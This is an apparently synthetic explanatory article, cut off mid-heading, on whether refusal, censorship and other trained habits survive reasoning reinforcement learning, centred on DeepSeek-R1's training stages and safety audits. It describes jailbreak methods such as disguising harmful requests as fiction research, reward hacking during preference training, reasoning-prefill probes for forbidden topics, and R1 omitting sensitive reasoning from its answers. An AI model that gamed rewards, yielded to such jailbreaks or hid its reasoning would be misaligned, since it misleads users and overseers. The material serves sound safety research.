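# Which Trained-in Behaviors Survive Reasoning Reinforcement Learning

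## What does reasoning reinforcement learning change in a model that is already trained?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust in several rounds of training. These rounds teach the model to answer a question instead of continuing it, decline to explain how to make a bomb, reply in the user's language, and name its maker when asked. Since late 2024, many developers have added reasoning reinforcement learning, a round that rewards the model for correct answers to problems a computer can check, mostly mathematics, code and logic. Researchers disagree about how it affects the earlier behaviors. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that safety held steady through this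 training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured more unsafe answers from the reasoning versions of open models. The two groups compared different things and counted differently, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. It adjusts the network's weights to predict each next token across trillions of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that every token counts equally at this stage, whatever its quality. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a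 pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format. It can also teach any habit that a developer can write down as an example conversation, such as refusing a request or naming its maker.

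In preference training, people, or a model of their judgments, pick the better of two whole responses, and training moves the model toward the better kind and away from the worse. Some developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts these preferences, and then train the original model to get higher scores from it. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without a reward model. According to Lambert, the main effect is on style, meaning tone, warmth and layout, but developers also used the method early on to make models harmless as well as helpful.

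Reasoning reinforcement learning replaces the learned judge with a verifiable reward, a rule or test that checks whether the final number matches the reference or the code passes its tests. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known case, a Chinese company's reasoning model whose training problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in the sciences, 17,000 in programming and 15,000 in logic. During this stage, the model comes to reason at greater length, checking its own steps and trying other routes.

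This order is common but not required. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one point in its training) released for three open models, and each was trained in a different order. OLMo 2 goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO and adds a final alignment stage. One line of OLMo 3 applies reinforcement learning straight to the pretrained model, with no SFT. DeepSeek-R1 follows yet another order, with rewards for harmlessness added only in its last reinforcement-learning stage. So a behavior in a finished reasoning model may date from before or after the reasoning training, and only the training record can show which.

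### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from its earlier work on mathematics. A step begins with sampling. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and DeepSeek-AI put 32 questions into each step, which makes 512 answers. A program then scores every answer, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. (A smaller matter, a reward for keeping the reasoning inside its designated tags, can stay aside here.) The raw score does not go into the update. GRPO converts it into an advantage, which measures how the answer did against the others in its group:

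advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers to one problem and the first two are right.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus the mean (0.5) | Divided by the standard deviation (0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. All four distances are 0.5, so the average squared distance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. This calculation divides by the size of the group, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by the size minus one, which would give estimates of about +0.87 and −0.87. The choice changes the size of the estimates, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, but not their signs.

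The update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers A and B and lowers it for C and D, with a cap on how much one step can gain from any single token. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if answer A contains a pointless detour or an odd turn of phrase, the update makes that more probable too.

If all four answers are right, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all four are wrong. (The standard deviation is zero in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which data trained a model, draws its reinforcement-learning test cases only from prompts whose answers produced non-zero advantages, presumably because the others would have left nothing to detect.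 A rare success gets a large advantage. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9, while each of the 15 wrong answers gets about −0.26.

### Habits that earn no reward

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems does not directly reward or penalize refusal. The problems include no harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, so the model's answers to such requests are never sampled or scored. Refusal can still change, because the same weights produce both algebra and refusals, and updates from training on algebra change those weights. According to Cho and colleagues' analysis, how far an unrewarded behavior drifts depends on how much the routes to correct answers overlap with the routes to unsafe ones.

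Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also gives a training signal to some general habits that appear in the answers, including the layout, the language of the chain of thought, and the readiness to admit ignorance. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. In GRPO, it gets a negative advantage whenever another answer in its group is correct. Training can therefore make a model less likely to decline to answer, even if nobody intended that. The way GRPO calculates advantages doesn't show whether this effect carries over from hard mathematics problems to harmful requests.

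Many recipes limit how far the model changes by adding a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The developer keeps a reference copy of the model. For each sampled answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the current model and the reference copy give to the answer's tokens, and subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the difference. Training then favors a change only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

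The effect of a KL penalty depends heavily on which copy of the model serves as the reference. DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the newest version of the model every 400 steps. Its pure reinforcement-learning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times. A penalty with a moving reference slows the model's drift but hardly limits the total change. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 3 has no KL penalty at all. Where a penalty is used, it compares the two copies on answers to the training questions and not on harmful requests, so it protects refusals only through the same shared weights that put them at risk.

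### Before and after what?

A behavior survives reasoning training if it is as frequent afterward as before, and erodes if it is rarer. It is restored if later training brings it back. Using any of these terms requires a measurement from before reasoning training, which researchers often do not have. They work with three kinds of comparison, some more useful than others.

The best evidence comes from measuring the same model before and after the reasoning stage. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on mathematics with GRPO and gave both versions the same harmful prompts. Because the weights start out identical, any difference comes from the training stage, including any rewards for format or safety that the developer mixed in. The comparison can show whether a behavior survives only if the earlier model had it. Some of the models that Cho and colleagues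 pooled rarely refused even before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of one prompt set. If that rate stays the same after training, it is weak evidence that refusals survive.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, and DeepSeek-R1 are sibling models, meaning that they were trained separately from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave both models a set of factual questions. V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. Because R1 was not trained from V3, and the two differ in their training examples, rewards and order of training stages, this gap does not show that R1 lost V3's caution.

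Comparisons between sibling models can mislead even when the training recipe is public, as OLMo 3 shows. Latif and colleagues found that the final Think model, built for explicit reasoning, answered 7.6% of the requests in one benchmark unsafely, against 3.9% for the conversational Instruct model. They warn that the branches differ in data and objectives, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the Instruct branch starts from Think's own SFT checkpoint and that both branches finish with the same reinforcement-learning stage. If so, the gap cannot be explained by one model having had reinforcement learning and the other not.

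The weakest comparison is between a distilled model and the model it started from. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on another model's outputs, and DeepSeek-AI released several small models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Tu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 factual questions unanswered and the R1 distillation of the 14B Qwen model left 102. This comparison can show the effect of imitating a reasoning model, which matters because many people run distilled models. It cannot show the effect of reinforcement learning, because the distillation used no reward. It also holds only if the distillation began from the Instruct model. If it began from the pretrained model, both models were trained from that model and neither is a later version of the other.

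### How researchers measure refusal

Researchers measure refusal by giving a model harmful requests and having a judge, nearly always another language model, label each answer. The share labeled harmful is the harmful-response rate, which is different from the refusal rate. DeepSeek-AI sorted answers to 1,120 test questions into unsafe, safe and rejected, where a safe answer engages with the question and adds suitable warnings. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of the questions and rejected 50.4%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 10.7% and rejected 3.6%. Their harmful-response rates were similar despite very different refusal rates, so a model could stop refusing and still keep its harmful-response rate.

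Safety results depend heavily on which model judges the responses. For *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 labeled the same 190 responses with the same instructions. They agreed on 83.7% of them, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1% as fully compliant and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that on adversarial tests they did only slightly better than chance and overstated how often attacks succeed. Adversarial tests are especially hard to judge, and judges can do better on other tests. DeepSeek-AI reports over 95% agreement between its judge and people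 on a sample of its own test. It had also dropped the usual smaller judge for HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, as unreliable.

Reasoning models are harder to evaluate for safety because a harmful chain of thought can come before a polite refusal. On HarmBench, where a higher score means safer, R1 without its external filter scored 35.0 when its reasoning was judged along with its answer and 58.0 when DeepSeek-AI hid the reasoning from the judge. V3 scored 67.0, so R1 trails it by 32 points or 9, depending on whether the reasoning is judged. Results also depend on whether the model reasons at all. Latif and colleagues judged only the final answers of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose users can switch reasoning on and off. The weights were the same, but 31.7% of answers were unsafe with reasoning off and 40.8% with it on.

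Measured rates of harmful answers also depend on the prompts. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of prompts, and one classifier found harmful answers to 10% of the requests on controversial topics and 27% of those on physical safety. The controversial-topics set has only 40 prompts, so the fall from 10% to 7.5% that they recorded for one model after training is a difference of one answer. "Harmful" can also cover more than a reader expects. DeepSeek-AI attributes R1's poor HarmBench score largely to copyright, including a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" that R1 did not refuse.

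Using the same judge and prompts before and after reasoning training reduces some of the effect of judge error, because a judge that is too strict with both versions may still measure the difference correctly. This works only if the judge errs equally on both versions, which it may not, since reasoning training makes answers longer and changes their structure.

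## In what order was DeepSeek-R1 taught its behaviors?

DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length, follows formatting instructions, refers to itself as "I" and gives censored answers on Chinese politics. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant, has most of the same habits, but DeepSeek-AI did not make R1 by training V3 to reason. It trained both models from V3-Base, and partway through R1's training it went back to V3-Base and started again with better data. R1's habits are therefore not V3's habits that survived reasoning training.

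The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2026, reports on three checkpoints between the starting point and the finished model, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. With R1-Zero included, the sequence looks like this:

| Checkpoint | Starting weights | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on a few thousand worked examples |
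| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 mixed examples |
| R1 | Dev3 | 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with general prompts and learned rewards in the last 400 |

### From V3-Base to Dev2

The first examples began as R1-Zero's output. DeepSeek-AI gathered thousands of reasoning problems, sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable layout. V3 then rewrote the reasoning and added a short summary. Human annotators had rewritten some of the reasoning to sound more like a person thinking aloud, and a language model imitated their versions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), an article in *Nature*, describes the motive in its supplement as "primarily product-driven", since users warm to reasoning in the first person.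 R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often, a habit it got from these examples rather than from learning to reason.

SFT on these examples turned V3-Base into Dev1. The V3 assistant had therefore already influenced R1's line through the text it rewrote. The examples were solutions to reasoning problems, so they probably taught Dev1 little about when to refuse, though the paper reports no test of this.

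DeepSeek-AI then trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning until its results on reasoning tasks levelled off, producing Dev2. The reward was mainly for correct answers and for keeping the chain of thought in the intended language. Because DeepSeek-AI was training against language mixing, this stage cannot show whether a language habit survives when it is not rewarded.

The documents are less clear about whether the stage included any prompts besides reasoning problems. The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions "non-reasoning data" for this stage, while the appendix on data says that the stage included only data that rules could score. Both statements can be true, because rules can score some tasks that involve no reasoning, such as answering in a given format. The *Nature* supplement lists 66,000 general prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness among the reinforcement-learning data, but does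 not say which stage used them. Scoring responses to such prompts requires a learned reward, which DeepSeek-AI introduced only near the end of R1's training. Dev2 had therefore probably practiced on few or no harmful requests.

### A second start from V3-Base

DeepSeek-AI assembled 804,745 examples for the next round of SFT. The *Nature* supplement gives the number of examples in each domain and their average length, which together determine each domain's share of the text.

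| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |

Most of the reasoning examples came from Dev2. DeepSeek-AI sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. When a rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-AI used V3 to compare it with a reference answer. It also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs.

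The general examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and what DeepSeek-AI calls "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about what the model is and who made it. Some come straight from the dataset DeepSeek-AI used for V3's own SFT. For some tasks V3 also wrote a chain of thought to go before the answer, but a simple greeting such as "hello" got none. This is the first time V3's conversational training enters R1's training directly, as examples to copy. Those examples could well include refusals and set answers on politics, since a developer would normally teach both during V3's SFT, but the paper does not say whether they do.

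DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned V3-Base, rather than Dev2, on this mixture. What Dev2 had learned could therefore survive in Dev3 only through the answers that DeepSeek-AI had sampled from Dev2. This step was largely a distillation of Dev2 into a fresh copy of V3-Base. The sampled answers were correct solutions to reasoning problems, so they would hardly have shown a habit of refusing harmful requests if Dev2 had one, and a refusal to solve a problem would have failed the filter.

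R1 also contains none of R1-Zero's weights, although DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero used 101,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours, about 69%. R1-Zero contributed example text, first through Dev1 and then less directly through Dev2. So a large part of the reinforcement learning behind R1's reasoning happened in other models, where it could not erode anything in R1.

DeepSeek-AI used the same 800,000 examples to train its small distilled models, so these also learned from some of V3's conversational data. The *Nature* supplement helps clarify which model the 14-billion-parameter distillation began from, which the comparison by Tu and colleagues left open. It lists Qwen2.5-14B, without the "Instruct" label it gives the starting point of the 70-billion-parameter Llama distillation. The 14B distillation and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct were therefore trained separately from the same base model, so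 the large difference in how many questions they leave unanswered is not evidence that distillation reduced the Instruct model's caution.

### The last 1,700 steps

Dev3 then went through a second stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. For about the first 1,300, the training signal came from rules, much as in the first stage. General prompts and preference rewards came in only for the last 400.

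DeepSeek-AI trained two reward models for the last stage, one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and one for safety on 106,000 safety-labeled prompts. The reinforcement-learning prompts included 12,000 questions meant to test harmlessness. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness score depended only on the final summary that the user reads. The safety score covered the whole response, including the chain of thought, so training at this stage could penalize harmful reasoning as well as harmful answers.

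One of the paper's training runs suggests a reason for keeping the preference stage short. The helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming fell. The *Nature* supplement treats this as reward hacking, meaning that the model finds responses that score well without being better.

On a Chinese set of short factual questions, R1 answered 63.7% correctly and V3 68.0%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the gap mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain queries after safety reinforcement learning, and puts R1's accuracy without that training at over 70%. If that is right, this final stage added refusals that were absent or rarer shortly before. Tu and colleagues, however, found that R1 left far fewer factual questions unanswered than V3. The two results could both hold if declining for lack of knowledge and declining on safety grounds are separate habits that different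 parts of the training changed. *DeepSeek-R1* does not describe the queries that R1 refused, so it is a guess that some were political.

### The scores at each stage

*DeepSeek-R1* reports benchmark results for every checkpoint, and three of the benchmarks measure something other than reasoning. IF-Eval tests whether a model's output follows the format specified in the prompt. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's. DeepSeek-AI showed GPT-4 Turbo only the final summaries, so that long chains of thought would not bias its judgments. The last column gives the finished V3 assistant's results for comparison.

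| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |

Only two neighboring pairs in this table, Dev1 to Dev2 and Dev3 to R1, show the same model before and after training. R1-Zero had not been taught to hold a conversation before reinforcement learning, so its low scores don't necessarily reflect damage from that training. The table has no column for V3-Base, so it cannot show whether R1-Zero got worse. Dev2 and Dev3 are separate branches from V3-Base, trained on different examples, so the gain from one to the other is not a before-and-after comparison either.

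The reasoning step, from Dev1 to Dev2, is the closest thing in the R1 record to a clean test of whether trained-in behaviors survive. Format-following hardly moved, from 71.7 to 72.0, while AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. Because the two judged benchmarks moved modestly and in opposite directions, general conversational quality probably stayed roughly the same. This is mild evidence for survival in a model whose conversational habits came from only a few thousand examples and might have been expected to be fragile. However, it comes from a single training history, so nobody can say how much the scores would vary if DeepSeek-AI repeated the stage.

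Scores rose much more from Dev3 to R1, by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. This stage combined about 1,300 steps on checkable problems with 400 steps that also rewarded responses people were expected to like. The table doesn't separate their effects, but judging roughly from the earlier reasoning step, rule-based rewards change these two scores little, so most of the gain probably came from the preference rewards. Some of it may reflect taste, since the reward and both benchmarks depend on which of two answers looks better. On IF-Eval, which is scored by rules, R1 gained 5.2 points but still finished below V3. DeepSeek-AI credits R1's format-following to instruction data in the final stages of SFT and reinforcement learning.

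### What the record leaves out

None of the three benchmarks measures refusal of harmful requests or political censorship, the two behaviors that people most often ask about. DeepSeek-AI's safety results compare the finished R1 with the finished V3 and with other companies' models, but include no figures for Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3. The paper therefore has before-and-after results for following a format and for writing answers that a judge prefers, but not for refusal or censorship. Dev1 had probably learned too little refusal for such a test to show much.

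The most useful missing checkpoint would be the one from about step 1,300 of the last stage. By then the model had learned to imitate V3's general examples and had practiced on checkable problems, but it had not yet been trained with a preference reward. If it refused as often as Dev3, refusal would have survived a short but real period of reasoning reinforcement learning. If it refused less often than Dev3, and R1 refused more often than it did, the last 400 steps would have restored the behavior.

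Without that measurement, the training order suggests only that much of what R1 seems to have kept may be behavior it learned after the main reasoning training. This is almost certain for anything R1 learned from the preference and safety rewards, which DeepSeek-AI introduced in the last 400 steps. It is only partly true of habits copied from V3's examples. DeepSeek-AI taught those after Dev2's reinforcement learning and in different weights, but before the 1,300 steps on checkable problems, and those steps could have weakened them.

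The origin of R1's political answers must also be inferred, because the paper does not give one. There are at least three plausible routes. The first is pretraining. V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and text published in China would carry official positions and omissions. (The *Nature* supplement also reports many answers written by OpenAI's models among those web pages, so V3-Base may have picked up some manners of a chat assistant, including ways of refusing, before any post-training.) The second is V3's general examples, which could have carried set political answers into Dev3. The third is the safety labels, which could have rewarded such answers at the end. DeepSeek-AI's own list of safety topics, drawn up for testing, includes threats to national security, which may be relevant. The second and third routes seem likelier to produce a set reply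 to a direct question, because both train the model on whole answers to users.

Outside auditors have not been able to narrow this down. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company zero both for naming its sources of new human-written data and for disclosing the instructions it gives to the people who write it. It also notes that DeepSeek has not fully explained how it acquired the data it used to turn V3 into R1. Anyone can run a partial check, because DeepSeek-AI released R1-Zero's weights. R1-Zero was not trained on V3's examples or with a preference reward, so any official line in its answers on Chinese politics would have to come from pretraining, or from the little that training on mathematics and code problems could add.

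## Why does DeepSeek-R1 censor Chinese politics so reliably and refuse harmful requests less reliably?

When a user asks DeepSeek-R1 directly about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square protests, the model nearly always refuses or gives the Chinese government's position. When a user asks for something harmful, R1 gives an unsafe answer about a quarter of the time on DeepSeek-AI's own test, and most of the time if the user disguises the request. DeepSeek-AI probably taught R1 both behaviors after most of the reasoning training, so little of the difference is likely to come from reasoning training wearing away the refusals but not the censorship. More of it comes from the form of the political answers, which are set replies that R1 gives without reasoning.

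### R1's answers on sensitive topics

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for prompts that R1 censors but other developers' models answer. An existing public set of 1,156 prompts on China was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, often because the requests were themselves harmful. The team instead drew 96 sensitive topics from an archive kept by China Digital Times, a bilingual news organization that collects articles deleted from the Chinese internet. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these topics, and the team gathered many more from Twitter and Reddit. They removed every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept the 10,030 English prompts that it censored.

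In 97.3% of these cases, R1 left its chain of thought empty and gave a set pro-government answer. On the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it wrote that the island had been Chinese territory since ancient times. In the other 2.7%, it also skipped its reasoning but refused outright. Naseh and colleagues defined both kinds of censorship by the missing reasoning, so these cases don't show how often R1 censors after reasoning. When R1 did reason first, it answered about 98% of the same prompts.

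The 10,030 prompts also can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors, because they include only prompts that R1 censored. So Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics and gave R1 all 2,880 without filtering them by how it responded. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of the questions on another 20. Its lowest reported rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of 1958. If no topic had a lower rate, R1 censored at least 95% of the 2,880 questions.

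R1 censored less often in some other languages. Given translations of the 10,030 prompts, it censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-AI emphasized some languages more than others in training. That is consistent with *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which reports that every question in R1's reinforcement learning was in Chinese or English. The censorship therefore carried over, but only partly, to languages in which DeepSeek-AI probably never trained it.

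R1's censorship did not carry over to summarization or translation. The team found none when they tested R1 on these tasks with 1,965 articles from the archive, which they had first translated into English, and 55 Wikipedia pages on the same topics.

### The comparison with V3

DeepSeek-V3 censored 1,344 of the 10,030 prompts, or 13.4%. Most of its outright refusals concerned Tiananmen Square. Comparing this rate with R1's 100% is somewhat unfair, because Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, and so discarded any that V3 would have censored but R1 answered. Suppose two models each censor 3,000 of 10,000 prompts, and they agree on 1,500. If a researcher keeps only the 3,000 that the first model censors, the first model will have a censorship rate of 100% and the second 50%, although the two censor equally often overall.

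The published numbers allow a rough check on how much this selection matters. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of the candidate questions, and about 1,030 of them reached the final set. So R1 censored nearly nine in ten of these questions before any were dropped based on its answers. Even if V3 had censored every discarded question, its rate on this group would rise by at most 11 points. The effect could be larger for prompts from social media, which make up the other 90% of the set and went through more stages of filtering. The best test would be to run V3 on the 2,880 balanced questions, which Naseh and colleagues don't report doing. Based on the figures they do give, I think selection exaggerates a gap that would be large anyway.

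R1 censors far more than V3, but both were trained from V3-Base, so pretraining alone cannot explain the difference. Reusing V3's fine-tuning examples can't fully explain it either, since V3 learned from the same examples. Something in R1's own post-training must have strengthened the censorship.

### What the distilled models suggest

DeepSeek-AI's six small distilled models, fine-tuned on the same examples as R1, censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. This suggests that the examples contained few censored answers, and that R1 learned to censor in its last stage of reinforcement learning, which the small models never went through. Naseh and colleagues also found that a few dozen censored examples could teach a small model to censor, so even a modest number should have had a noticeable effect on the distilled models.

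*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result on one of the same models. It describes a program that finds what a model refuses without starting from a list of topics. The program writes the opening words of the model's reasoning, such as a claim to remember a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. Each topic the model names is used to start another round. The model also writes six requests about each topic, and the program counts the topic as refused if the model refuses at least half of them. In a test on Tülu 3 8B, whose safety training data is public, the method recovered 83% of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse.

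They then ran it on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek-AI had distilled from R1. The distilled model refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship itself, all of which the original Llama-3.3-70B answered. This compares the same model before and after distillation, so the change must come from DeepSeek-AI's examples. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled model censored only 0.15% of their prompts.

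The two teams probably ran the model differently. The chain of thought was empty in 96% of the refusals that Rager and colleagues examined. In the runs by Naseh and colleagues, this model gave few censored answers, all of them after some reasoning. Some software for running these models inserts the start of the reasoning, which makes an empty chain of thought much rarer. If Naseh and colleagues used such a setup for the small models, it would have suppressed the censorship they were counting. Neither paper tests this explanation.

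The wording of the refusals also suggests that R1 learned to censor partly from its fine-tuning examples. Naseh and colleagues print a refusal from R1 that begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and goes on to describe a helpful and harmless assistant. One of the distilled models gave the identical reply to a question about Tiananmen Square. The small models had no reward training, so they most likely learned the sentence by copying it. The final stage of R1's training may then have made such refusals more frequent. If R1 sometimes gave a set answer and sometimes a frank one to the same question, a safety reward that favored the set answer would have made it more common. DeepSeek-AI has not said whether its safety reward favored the set answer.

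The company Perplexity retrained the distilled Llama model to answer political questions, and at full numerical precision it did. But when Rager and colleagues tested a version with its weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory, it refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered. The retraining had apparently suppressed the censorship without removing it.

### An audit in Chinese

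Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used the same news archive and found much less censorship. They asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's paid interface, to comment on 646 social issues. The service blocked four topics and returned nothing for another eight, a total of 1.9%. For 72 more topics, or 11.1%, R1 reasoned about the topic but then wrote an answer that contained none of the topic's key words. None of this happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

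Those rates are far below the 99.6% that Naseh and colleagues measured in Chinese, for at least two reasons. First, Qiu and colleagues looked for answers that left out the topic, so an answer that named Taiwan and then repeated the official line would not have counted as censored. Second, R1 reasoned about every topic it replied to in their runs, and it censors much less when it reasons.

The study also looked for subtler omissions. For each topic, V3 wrote an answer based on R1's reasoning, and this was compared with R1's own answer. R1's answers contained fewer words about transparency, government accountability and civic action. The comparison was based on the mistaken belief that R1 hands its reasoning to a base model to write the final answer. R1 writes both, so the comparison mixes suppression with ordinary differences between the two models. It still suggests that R1 can reason openly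 and then leave the sensitive parts out of its answer.

### R1 and V3 on harmful requests

DeepSeek-AI tested both models without the external filter that protects its own service. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in those tests, followed by HarmBench results from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning. Lower figures indicate safer answers.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
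| DeepSeek-AI, all 1,120 questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| Discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Illegal behavior | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Harm to people | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-AI, with jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| HarmBench, direct requests | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| HarmBench, with jailbreaks | 66.0% | 72.5% |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model drops its refusal, for example by presenting a recipe for poison as research for a novel. DeepSeek-AI combined its questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. R1 rejected only 1.9% of the resulting prompts, and its rate of unsafe answers rose by 61 percentage points, compared with 19 for V3. In *Thoughtology*, R1 itself wrote the jailbreaks, and they worked on nearly every model. On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google, they raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.5% to 73.0%. So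 of the two kinds of jailbreak, R1 is unusually vulnerable only to DeepSeek-AI's templates.

On plain requests, R1 did worse than V3 mainly on illegal behavior and harm to people. Part of the reason may be that a detailed, competent answer in these areas does more damage than a vague one. Copyright questions, which DeepSeek-AI blames for R1's HarmBench score, can hardly explain the 12-point gap on illegal behavior, a category that covers violence, drugs and cybercrime. DeepSeek-AI nonetheless praises R1's handling of illegal behavior in the text of the *Nature* supplement. That praise fits only the filtered service, where the unsafe share falls to 6.6%. Without the filter, R1 has the highest unsafe share of the six models compared.

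R1 does well on some safety tests. *DeepSeek-R1* reports safety scores of 97.5 for R1 and 95.3 for V3 on Simple Safety Tests, a set of requests about subjects such as suicide, scams and child abuse.

None of this shows that reasoning training eroded R1's refusals, because R1 was not trained from V3 and may never have learned to refuse as reliably. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* mentions both possibilities, saying that the gap raises questions about the safety effects of reasoning training and that R1's harmful answers are unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training.

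### When DeepSeek-AI taught each behavior

There is little sign that R1's censorship is more reliable than its refusals because DeepSeek trained the censorship later. The late fine-tuning examples could have taught both behaviors, and the safety reward in the last 400 steps trained R1 to refuse harmful requests at least as late as any training in censorship.

R1 was taught to censor late in training, which helps explain why it censors at all, since the habit had to survive only a short final stretch of rule-based training. But R1 was also taught to refuse harmful requests late, so timing cannot explain why it learned to censor so much better.

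### A reply without reasoning

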